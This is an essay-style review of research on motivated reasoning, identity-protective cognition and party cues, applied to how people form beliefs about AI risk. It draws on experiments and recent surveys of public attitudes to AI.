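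Tom may distrust the group because he dislikes its conclusions. A motive can shape both what people believe at the start and how much weight they give to new evidence, according to *Is ideologically motivated reasoning rational?*, an article from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group associated with the Yale law professor Dan Kahan. People then seem to be judging the evidence by their earlier beliefs, when the motive has influenced both the beliefs and the judgment. But nobody could establish this about Tom by watching him read one report. They would have to find out where his distrust came from.

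### Why the classic experiments are ambiguous

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this problem in a 2019 review, *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. A person who dismisses a climate scientist's findings may be defending a party's position, or may want the truth and consider other sources more credible. In most studies, people with either motive would give the same answers.

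Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, applied a similar objection to two standard experiments. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same study to everyone but tell some participants that it reached a conclusion they like and others that it reached one they dislike. In "party cue" experiments, researchers attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly party. If participants rate the welcome version more highly, researchers often infer motivated reasoning.

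The inference works only if the switch affects people's judgement solely through what they want to believe. But switching a study's conclusion also changes how well it fits with everything else the reader knows. Someone with no stake in the weather will suspect a garden thermometer that shows 45°C on a January morning in London, but would have trusted it had it shown 5°C. Readers likewise learn something from a party label about who finds the information convincing, and they may sensibly take that into account.

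The most famous experiment in this tradition, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979, is also less clear than its reputation suggests. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Each side criticised the methods of the study it disagreed with and ended up more extreme. But the experimenters had given participants criticisms of both studies. Kunda points out that when participants had read only one study and no criticisms, both sides moved towards its conclusion.

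Alexander Coppock, a political scientist, found the same thing in a large collection of survey experiments, described in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023). Groups that started far apart usually moved in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they read the same information. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) cites Coppock's work, among others, against the view that partisan bias is pervasive or inevitable. Parallel movement counts against the common belief that contrary evidence makes people hold their views more firmly. Motives could still play a part, because one group may have moved less than the evidence warranted.

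Perhaps the participants in these experiments didn't care enough to resist the evidence. In *The Fairest Test*, a political scientist raises this worry after repeatedly finding, to his surprise, that even sceptics moved towards the evidence on Covid-19. He decided that a fair test would involve first asking each person what they cared about and then tailoring arguments to their answers, which a language model could make practical. The worry also applies to AI, because most voters have little invested in the subject, so experiments on the public may reveal little about people who have built a career on it.

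Druckman now thinks the case for motivated reasoning about climate change is strong. In *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026) conclude that it both creates and sustains the divide between the parties. Their evidence includes an experiment in which conservative Republicans avoided the article about climate change on an imitation page of Google results more than liberal Democrats did. It also includes a study that combined smartphone locations in Florida with election results. In 2017, people in Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow a hurricane evacuation advisory than people in Democratic-leaning ones, although there had been no such gap in earlier hurricanes.

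The Florida result is striking because a mistake about a hurricane can be fatal, so the residents who stayed at home were doing more than giving a loyal answer to a pollster. But the result doesn't show whether they stayed because of motivated reasoning or because they distrusted official warnings. Residents who had come to regard the warnings as exaggerated would also have stayed, whatever they hoped was true.

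### Experiments that isolate a motive

In the conference presentation *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that researchers now mostly agree that a valid test of motivated reasoning has to vary the motive. The experimenter must either change what participants want to believe while keeping their information the same, or use a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing.

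Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, took the latter route. Participants first estimated a politically sensitive quantity, such as a crime figure, by giving the value they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them that the truth was higher (or lower) than their estimate, and they judged whether the source was honest. An honest source would say "higher" if the truth was above the estimate, while a source that always lied would say it if the truth was below. The participant considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an unbiased participant has no reason to trust the source any more or less than before.

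Participants still found sources more believable when the message suited their politics. This happened on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. Maya and Tom's excuse does not apply here, because the design already accounts for each person's starting belief.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning using the order in which people receive information. Under Bayes' rule, the order doesn't affect the final belief, just as 2 × 3 equals 3 × 2. But if learning which side to root for makes people read more selectively, learning it first should have a bigger effect than learning it later.

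Researchers recruited 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans and showed them six real ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as backed by Democrats or by Republicans. Some participants saw the politicians' endorsements before reading a reason for or against the proposition, and others saw them afterwards. The order had no detectable effect on how participants said they would vote. Yet participants showed all the usual signs of bias. They rated reasons that fitted their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. Researchers running older experiments would have counted these results as evidence of motivated reasoning.

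In a second experiment the researchers left out the parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. This time it mattered whether people learned their side before or after reading the information. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent.

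Thaler's result and the first of these experiments may both be right. Thaler asked about long-running party disputes, while Little and Nunnari chose ballot propositions that had not divided the parties, so participants may have had little to defend. For most voters, AI is probably still more like one of those propositions. Advocates, company spokespeople and politicians are in the same position as the participants in the second experiment, because they know which side they will argue before they read the next safety report. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that researchers should pay more attention to the beliefs of politicians and activists and less to those of ordinary voters.

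### Motivated numeracy and the table test

Researchers can also test for motivated reasoning by giving people a problem with a definite answer and checking whether they get it wrong more often when the answer is unwelcome. The problem is usually a table of four numbers. This table comes from a German experiment on self-driving cars, but participants did not see the last column.

| | Test drives without a dangerous fault | Test drives with a dangerous fault | Share without a fault |
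|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Self-driving cars | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The self-driving cars did better, with 107 of 128 test drives going well, compared with 223 of 298 for conventional cars. The conventional cars seem better at a glance because 223 is the largest number in the table, but they also had far more test drives. To find the answer, a reader has to add up each row and then compare the shares that went well.

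Kahan, Peters and colleagues made this task famous in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). Some participants saw numbers on whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others saw the same numbers as evidence on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between the political sides was largest among the most numerate.

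The researchers proposed that people who are good with numbers use the skill selectively. They do the arithmetic, and so find the error, only when they dislike their first impression. If the researchers are right, better education is unlikely to settle disputes about technology, since it would make people better at defending their side.

Later studies have cast doubt on the idea. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale, with criteria for success fixed in advance. They again found that people tended to give answers that suited their politics, but found no good evidence that this tendency grew with numerical ability in the way the theory predicted. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample.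 In a Swedish experiment about refugees and crime, the more numerate participants were less biased.

The effect of cognitive ability may vary by topic. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their own position. But on some topics higher ability made bias worse, and bias was greater on complex topics than on simple ones. AI risk is complex, but the dispute about numeracy is too unsettled for us to predict whether expertise makes people fairer or more partisan about it.

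The German experiments tested whether opinions about AI have a similar effect. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, recruited two samples of German adults from an online panel. The 1,692 people in the first sample saw a table on how satisfied residents were with how parking permits were processed. The 2,464 people in the second saw the parking permit table and another on predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. Before seeing the tables, all the participants answered questions about their feelings towards AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly.

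For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four tables. Two were placebos with neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". The other two contained the same numbers but labelled one row as the work of AI and the other as human or conventional. The researchers swapped the rows within each pair, so in the AI pair, AI came out ahead in one table and behind in the other. Participants then chose which row showed the better performance.

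With neutral labels, feelings about AI had no effect on how often people chose correctly. When the parking table mentioned AI, people whose feelings strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 points more likely to choose it than people in the placebo group, and people whose feelings strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The effect was similarly strong for cars. For reoffending, people did worse when the correct answer was unwelcome, but not significantly better when it was welcome.

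Opinions about regulation mattered much less. They clearly reduced accuracy only on reoffending, by up to 15 points when the correct answer was unwelcome. They made no significant difference for parking permits, and Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about the slight effect for cars. The researchers also found no substantial difference between people of different political ideologies. In this sample, liking or disliking AI seems to have distorted judgement more than politics did.

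The distortion may not have come from a wish, though. The placebo tables rule out differences in arithmetic between AI's admirers and critics as the explanation, but they don't rule out prior beliefs, because the label "artificial intelligence" brings to mind what a person already thinks about AI. In the parking experiment only 52 per cent of the answers were correct, when guessing would have given 50. Many participants probably couldn't work out the table and would naturally have fallen back on their general opinion of which option is better. The answers they chose between were also statements about the world, such as "Self-driving cars are more reliable than conventional automobiles", and a person may reasonably hesitate to accept one on the strength of a single table.

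Hemesath and Tepe accept part of this, noting that people may treat the table as one piece of evidence to weigh against their earlier beliefs. They propose varying the stated source of the data, for instance between an independent scientific body and a partisan think tank. The experiments do show that a published performance test will not be enough on its own to convince people with strong feelings about AI. However, they concern everyday uses of AI in one country, and no participant had to judge whether AI could escape human control.

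### Arguments from motive

In public debate, people rarely wait for an experiment before accusing each other of motivated reasoning. A common argument about AI risk is that those who warn of it believe in it for the sake of money or status, so it isn't real. With each step written out, it goes like this:

1. These people say that AI could cause human extinction.
2. They gain money or status if others believe them.
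3. So they believe it because of the gain, and not because of the evidence.
4. A belief that someone holds because of a gain is false.
5. So AI could not cause human extinction.

The first two statements are often easy to establish, but having something to gain from a belief doesn't show that a person holds it for that reason. A researcher at an institute focused on extinction risk may have taken the job because she was already worried. Her donors may have chosen to fund people who agreed with them, without influencing anything she wrote. This can still distort the debate by making one side louder than its arguments deserve, but it doesn't make anyone insincere.

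A self-serving belief can still be true. A locksmith profits from telling people that their locks are weak, but some locks are weak. Knowing why someone believes a claim doesn't remove the need to check the evidence for it.

The argument has the same fault in reverse. Suppose an AI company expects regulation to cut its profits and pays for research that concludes the danger is imaginary. By the same five steps, that conclusion is false and the danger is real. Since both sides receive funding, the argument would prove both that AI could cause extinction and that it couldn't. Anyone who uses it only against industry-funded doubt, or only against donor-funded alarm, has already picked a side.

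What people stand to gain doesn't divide neatly by side. In his "Trojan horse" remark, Vance accused AI companies of profiting from alarm, presumably through rules that suit them. Critics of AI have interests too. May, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, attributes much of the hostility to AI among writers, artists and academics to fear for their income and standing. That fear could well explain why they accept bad arguments, but someone must first show that the arguments are bad. The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that they are.

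### Doubt as a political tool

Companies sometimes pay to spread doubt. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) considered whether companies and their allies might promote doubt about AI risk as the tobacco industry did about the risks of smoking. From the 1950s, tobacco companies claimed that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven, so that governments would hold off regulating. Others later used the same method against climate science. Keeping the scientific argument open was enough to delay new rules, so they didn't have to win it.

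In 2018 there was little sign of a campaign of doubt about superintelligence. Baum found that some AI researchers appeared to express doubt to protect their field's reputation and funding, which had suffered before when grand predictions failed. There were only hints of companies doing the same. But Baum thought a campaign could be very effective, partly because uncertainty about a technology that does not yet exist is so hard to resolve. Many of the people best qualified to judge the danger also have a conflict of interest, because they work for the companies that would be regulated.

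The comparison with tobacco only partly fits the present. Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Baum had already observed that companies might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation. That possibility makes the theory harder to test, because both denial and alarm can count as evidence that a company is protecting its profits.

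A more serious objection is that the comparison gives people an easy way to smear sincere sceptics. The tobacco companies disputed a link that research had established. No comparable finding exists about superintelligence, and Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right. It would be absurd to treat a long-standing critic like Gary Marcus as a spokesman for the AI companies. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, written by an artist for Tech Policy Press, describes policy discussions in which people who raise doubts apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, agreement in those discussions is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expect to be punished for dissent will seem to agree whatever they think. The attacks that portrayed Jacob Coxon as a Democratic operative put the same kind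 of pressure on people who want to warn about AI risk.

### When a motive is a fair reason to discount testimony

Motives do matter when a listener has to take someone's word. Suppose a company scientist would publicly deny a danger 95 per cent of the time if it didn't exist and 80 per cent of the time if it did, and would otherwise admit it. Her denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, in favour of safety, and should hardly change anyone's mind. But if she admits the danger, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.05, or 4, in favour of its being real. The pressure on her to deny the danger makes an admission much more informative than a denial. This is why it mattered that Coxon gave up unvested shares when he resigned, although that supports only his sincerity and he could still be wrong.

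A worthless denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave listeners' beliefs unchanged and gives them no reason to believe the opposite. Treating a company's reassurance as evidence of danger requires assuming that the company is more likely to offer reassurance when it has something to hide.

The discount should be larger when other people can check less of the claim. A mathematical proof is equally good whoever paid for it, and so is an experiment that rivals have repeated. A developer's statement that its unreleased model passed internal safety tests deserves a larger discount, because outsiders can't run the tests and the developer chooses which results to publish. So does a campaign group's account of an alarming incident if the group won't release the records. In both cases, a listener can fairly ask what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different, and the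 speaker's past conduct helps answer that. ExxonMobil's publicity questioned the basic science of climate change even though the company's own scientists had confirmed it. That record, unlike profits alone, justifies distrust of the company's later statements.

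## Identity-protective cognition: do group values shape beliefs about AI risk?

Unlike ExxonMobil in the dispute over climate change, most people have no money at stake in whether AI is dangerous, but they do want to keep the good opinion of their friends, relatives and colleagues. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's beliefs in line with those of a group one values. Dan Kahan developed the idea to explain why disputes about risk persist even when good evidence is easy to find. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* and elsewhere, he contrasted it with the more familiar explanation that the public knows too little science.

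### The cost of disagreeing with friends

Kahan starts from the premise that one person's opinion about a public risk has little effect on the outcome. Suppose a voter's opinion of a law to slow AI development has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding whether it passes, and the wrong decision would cost her the equivalent of $100,000. A mistaken opinion then costs her one cent on average. But if her friends associate worry about AI with the other side, disagreeing with them may lose her invitations, business contacts and standing in her church, which together are worth $100 to her. She is therefore better off agreeing with them, whether or not they are right.

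Other voters are in the same position, so each group keeps the belief that suits its members, and the country may make the wrong decision at a cost of $100,000 per person. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a way of thinking that is rational for each person can harm everyone.

The calculation assumes that the voter cares only about herself. But the law would affect about 340 million Americans, so a one in ten million chance of preventing the mistake is worth $3.4 million to the country. If she cares about a stranger's loss one ten-thousandth as much as her own, that chance is worth $340 to her, more than her friends' approval is worth. A senator or the head of an AI company also has far more influence than a voter and can't assume that being wrong will make no difference, although their allies may put more pressure on them too.

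Dissent has social consequences only if other people notice and mind. The voter can keep quiet, or tell her friends what they want to hear while believing something else. There is also little evidence that most Americans face much social pressure over AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots why not, fewer than one in five cited fear of judgement. However, that question was about using AI, not about fearing it. Someone who works for an AI company or a safety group may also risk much more by dissenting.

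Kunda argued that people can't simply decide to believe something, even when agreeing with others would benefit them. They may also agree with their friends because they rely on them for information. Kahan and Landrum (2017) point out in *A Tale of Two Vaccines* that nobody can check most of science personally, so people learn what experts think from others whom they trust and whose values they share. This usually works well, and it would lead the voter to agree with her friends even if she didn't care what they thought of her. Good evidence for identity-protective cognition has to rule out this explanation, which is difficult.

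### Measuring worldviews

Kahan's studies mostly sort people by "worldview" instead of party, using two scales:

- **Individualist to communitarian.** Individualists think people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society. Communitarians think society should look after its members, even if this limits individual choice.
- **Hierarchical to egalitarian.** Hierarchs accept a social order with clear ranks and roles. Egalitarians want wealth, power and status to be more equal, including between races and between men and women.

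The scales adapt the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people's ideas about how society should work influence which dangers they fear. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan describes his approach as one of several competing ways to test their theory.

According to Kahan, individualists play down the risks of technology because admitting them would justify restrictions on markets. Hierarchs do so because complaints about such risks challenge the people in charge. Egalitarians tend to resent industry as a source of inequality, and communitarians see it as a symbol of unrestrained self-interest, so both take the risks more seriously. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians should therefore differ most.

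### An experiment on nanotechnology

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested these expectations on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Over 80 per cent of people had heard little or nothing about it. In December 2006 the researchers surveyed 1,862 American adults online. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher scores favoured the benefits.

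| Group | Average with definition only | Average with added information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The information hardly affected the overall average, but it moved the two groups in opposite directions. Without it, hierarchical individualists were 0.08 points less favourable to nanotechnology than egalitarian communitarians, but with it they were 0.24 points more favourable.

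The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), presents this as evidence against the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that people would like nanotechnology more as they learned about it. The hypothesis came from polls in which people who knew about nanotechnology viewed it more favourably. In Braman and colleagues' survey, 81 per cent of people familiar with nanotechnology thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. More likely, some other trait, such as individualism, made people both less worried about risk and more interested in learning about technology. Similarly, if a poll finds that people who know more about AI also like it more,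 their knowledge may not be the reason.

The swing of 0.32 points between the two groups is small on a scale from 1 to 4. Participants were also probably not protecting an identity. Most had barely heard of nanotechnology, so their friends probably had no position on it for them to defend. They may have applied their general opinion of industry to a new industrial product, as honest readers with different starting beliefs would. The experiment is better evidence that values shape first impressions of a technology than that people conform to a group.

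### Science literacy and climate change

Climate change is a better case for studying conformity, because many Americans know which side their group is on. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the danger from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their ability to work with numbers. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If ignorance explained the dispute, they should have been more worried.

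The averages hid opposite trends in two groups. Concern rose slightly with scores among egalitarian communitarians but fell among hierarchical individualists. The two groups were therefore furthest apart among the highest scorers.

Kahan gives the same explanation for this as for the handgun results, that skilled reasoners are better at defending their side. But the researchers did not change anyone's science literacy, so other explanations are possible. People who know more science may also follow the news more closely, and so know better what the politicians and commentators they trust think about the climate. People on opposite sides would then disagree more, even if they all wanted only the truth.

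The pattern also depends on the topic. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found it in American survey data on climate change, stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, but found little political or religious division over nanotechnology or genetically modified food (*Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, 2017). The Cultural Cognition Project itself stresses that only a few risks become contested between cultural groups.

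### Why one vaccine caused a fight and another didn't

To explain why a risk becomes contested, Kahan and Landrum compared the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. After the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all children, states across the country required it for school attendance, with little controversy. In 2006 the agency recommended the HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of state legislatures considered making it compulsory, and all but one decided against it. By 2013, hepatitis B coverage was 90 per cent, while only 33 per cent of girls and 7 per cent of boys had completed the HPV course, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

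Kahan and Landrum blame the controversy over the HPV vaccine on decisions by its manufacturer, Merck. Merck asked for fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to females, because only they faced a risk serious enough to justify a faster review. Journalists soon asked whether the vaccine would encourage promiscuity. Merck also paid for a campaign for state laws requiring vaccination, led by a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered vaccination for schoolgirls. The state legislature overturned the order after journalists discovered the donations. The hepatitis B vaccine had been introduced with less publicity. Public health boards added it to their lists, and parents heard about it from doctors they had chosen themselves.

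Evidence supports the idea that the path mattered. Groups representing religious conservatives had publicly promised not to oppose approval of the HPV vaccine if no legislature made it compulsory. In a 2010 experiment, Kahan and his colleagues showed people arguments about the vaccine from fictional experts. Opinion divided further when the experts who shared participants' values argued for the side those participants already favoured, but the division disappeared when the experts swapped sides. Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* reports that news stories about group conflict over the vaccine also increased polarisation.

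But the vaccines differed in more than how they were introduced. Doctors gave the hepatitis B vaccine to both sexes, and later to infants. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so parents could accept the vaccine without thinking about their daughters' sex lives. The difference in coverage is also weak evidence, because schools required the hepatitis B vaccine but mostly not the HPV vaccine.

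In 2008 England's health service began offering the HPV vaccine to girls but not boys, and about 80 per cent of the 12- and 13-year-olds in the first group completed the course. This gives Kahan and Landrum some support, because it shows that a vaccine for girls against a sexually transmitted infection can succeed. But English parents faced a different choice from American ones, because nurses gave the vaccine free at school and it was not compulsory.

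The vaccine case also fits poorly with Kahan's argument that people conform because their group's disapproval would hurt them more than a mistaken belief would. A parent who wrongly rejects a vaccine puts her own child at risk. If American parents still followed their group, they may have done so because they trusted its members' judgement rather than because they feared disapproval.

### What the thesis predicts for AI

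Applied to AI, Kahan's thesis predicts that hierarchical individualists will be relaxed about the danger and egalitarian communitarians will be worried. The gap should be widest among the people who know most. Both predictions apply only once people see AI as a dispute between groups like their own and groups unlike them. This condition makes the thesis hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any lack of division by saying that AI is not yet contested. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask people separately whether they think such groups disagree about AI.

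*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) provides an early test, using a survey of 3,524 American adults from May 2021, 18 months before the release of ChatGPT. Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as the thesis predicts, but so were egalitarians, who are usually more suspicious of new technology. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken social hierarchies.

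The researchers' statistical model used four values to predict opinions about AI: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Including these values raised the share of variation in support for government regulation that the model explained from 8 to 20 per cent. However, the scale for scepticism about technology included statements such as "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". Anyone who agrees with that is already close to being worried about AI, so part of the improvement probably comes from measuring much the same attitude twice.

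O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students on an AI course in an online master's programme. Most had jobs in technology, though only about 12 per cent worked directly on AI. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did, and for self-driving cars the difference was 1.29 points. People whose careers depend on AI might well want to believe that it does good. But the students rated recommendation systems, a very profitable use of AI, 0.16 points lower than the public did. They were also younger, better paid and more often male, all traits associated with support for AI among the public.

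The survey covered uses of AI such as medical diagnosis, policing and weapons, but not the risk of losing control of AI, and few respondents can have used a chatbot. Its results suggest that views on AI did not initially divide along the cultural lines that Kahan found for other technologies, but they can't establish how views divide now.

### Knowledge and party in recent surveys

More recent surveys rarely use Kahan's scales, but they do report party and education. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. So did 48.1 per cent of people with a four-year degree and 48.3 per cent of people who had not gone beyond high school.

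The flat result for education doesn't refute Kahan on its own, because average concern in the climate study also hardly varied with science literacy, even though the two groups moved apart as literacy rose. But Democrats and Republicans are almost equally worried about AI, which makes such a split unlikely. Suppose that 40 per cent of each party's supporters have degrees, and that among graduates Democrats are 15 points more worried than Republicans. For the overall gap to be under 2 points, Republicans without degrees would have to be about 7 points more worried than Democrats without degrees. That is possible, but Kahan's thesis predicts that the gap should shrink among people who know less, not reverse. The comparison is rough, because a degree is a poor measure of knowledge about AI and party is not the same as worldview.

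Views on AI's benefits differed more by trust in science than by party. Eom and colleagues found that 36.6 per cent of people with the most trust in science as an institution expected AI to be mostly or very beneficial for society, compared with 18.0 per cent of those with the least. The parties differed by 2 points. On risk, the high-trust and low-trust groups were 4.5 points apart, so people who trust science were more hopeful about AI but not much less worried. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, also found that concern about AI was associated with trust in science, experience with chatbots and a preference for precaution over unrestricted innovation.

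Views of the AI industry seem to be dividing along more familiar party lines. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Several other technology companies' scores were also higher among Republicans, though Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. Greater Republican sympathy for a large industry fits Kahan's account of individualists and hierarchs, but people can like a company without thinking its product is safe.

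### Identities other than party

Age and gender divided people more than party did in Eom and colleagues' survey. Among adults aged 18 to 25, 57.4 per cent thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to think so. Pew Research Center (2026) found a wider gap between parties (20 points) than between men and women (14 points) on whether the United States should lead the world in AI.

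A gap between young and old people's views on AI risk does not show that either group is protecting an identity. A 20-year-old may fear AI because she is about to look for her first job, not because her friends would disapprove of optimism. To attribute her fear to identity, researchers would have to show that she thinks of herself as a member of her generation and that this affects how she judges the evidence.

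Differences that look political can also come from occupation. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, studied a Gallup panel of 17,369 people. In late 2025, 27.8 per cent of Democrats and 22.5 per cent of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared people with similar education, industries and occupations. Democrats were more likely to be graduates and to work in jobs where AI was more useful. Politics may still have had an indirect effect if it influenced which jobs people chose. The two parties' supporters were also almost equally likely to think AI or other technology would eliminate their job within five years, at 14.1 and 13.1 per cent.

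The pattern may differ outside work. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI.

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) concludes that heavy use, rather than party or age, divides Americans over AI. It reports that the 18 per cent of Americans who used AI several times a day trusted the heads of AI companies to make decisions about AI more than they trusted Congress, by 44 to 34 per cent. But people who already like AI will tend to use it more, so the survey can't show that heavy use changed anyone's opinion, still less that heavy users see themselves as a group.

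The same caution applies to people who avoid AI, because for most of them avoiding it is probably not an identity. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and six in ten of these non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that lack of interest was a major reason.

Experience of using AI may also matter more in some countries than in others. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans about how developers should control what AI systems produce. Personal experience with AI predicted people's answers better in Germany than in the United States. Political ideology mattered more in the United States for views on whether AI should portray society as it ought to be.

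Religion may divide opinion on AI, but surveys often leave it out. Eom and colleagues break their results down by party, age, gender, education, income and trust in science, but not by faith. In their survey, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that AI would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 29 per cent agreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. These views resemble religious objections to stem cell research. Drummond and Fischhoff found that Americans were divided on that research by religion as well as politics. Both parties have many religious voters, so a religious divide over AI could cut across party lines.

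*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, could help show whether thinking about a different identity changes people's views. The trial, with 600 to 800 participants, is due to end on 1 November. After reporting what they expect from AI, some participants reflect on an economic group they belong to, some on a cultural group, and some on neither. All then divide $100 among four organisations that address different economic and social problems. The registry entry, last updated on 6 September, contains no results.

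With 800 participants, Wang's trial can reliably detect a difference between how two identity groups respond only if that difference is about half a standard deviation or more. The swing in the nanotechnology experiment was about 0.36 of a standard deviation, if scores there had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the trial could easily miss an effect of that size. Participants report their expectations before they reflect on an identity, so the trial can test whether identity changes which problems they want to spend money on, but not whether it changes how dangerous they think AI is.

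## Party cues: how a new issue acquires party sides

People can align their beliefs with a group only once the group has a position, and for years neither American party had a clear one on AI risk. A party's leaders usually set its position. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may use to form their own view. A president's speech or a list of who voted for a bill can be a cue.

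### Borrowing an opinion

The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people don't have a settled view on every question a pollster might ask. They half-remember a jumble of points, many of which started with politicians and commentators, and answer with whatever comes to mind. A message can affect their answer only if they receive it and accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. People tend to reject messages they recognise as coming from the other side.

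If this is right, people who follow politics most closely should be the most united when the parties' leaders agree and the furthest apart when the leaders split. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders in both parties supported the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives did too. By 1970 the leaders had divided, and well-informed liberals had turned against the war while well-informed conservatives mostly still backed it.

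Voters might also agree with their leaders because they chose leaders who already agreed with them. Gabriel Lenz tested this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their public pension contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Voters who learned during the campaign where the candidates stood tended to keep their candidate and change their view of the proposal.

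### Shortcut or loyalty

Following a leader can be sensible. Suppose a voter has found that she agrees with her senator on nine out of ten issues she understands well. If the senator opposes a bill on AI audits that the voter hasn't read, the voter can reasonably guess that she would oppose it too. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing ballot measures about insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew what the insurance industry wanted, voted much like people who knew the details.

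A loyal voter, by contrast, adopts a position because it is the party's, whether or not the leader is a good guide to the subject. Geoffrey Cohen's 2003 experiments are the usual evidence. Liberal students supported a harsh welfare policy when they thought Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one when they thought Republicans did. Most denied that the party label had influenced them. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites this work, along with a study by Hill and Huber in which people changed their positions after learning how each party had voted in Congress, but it notes evidence that cues sometimes have little effect.

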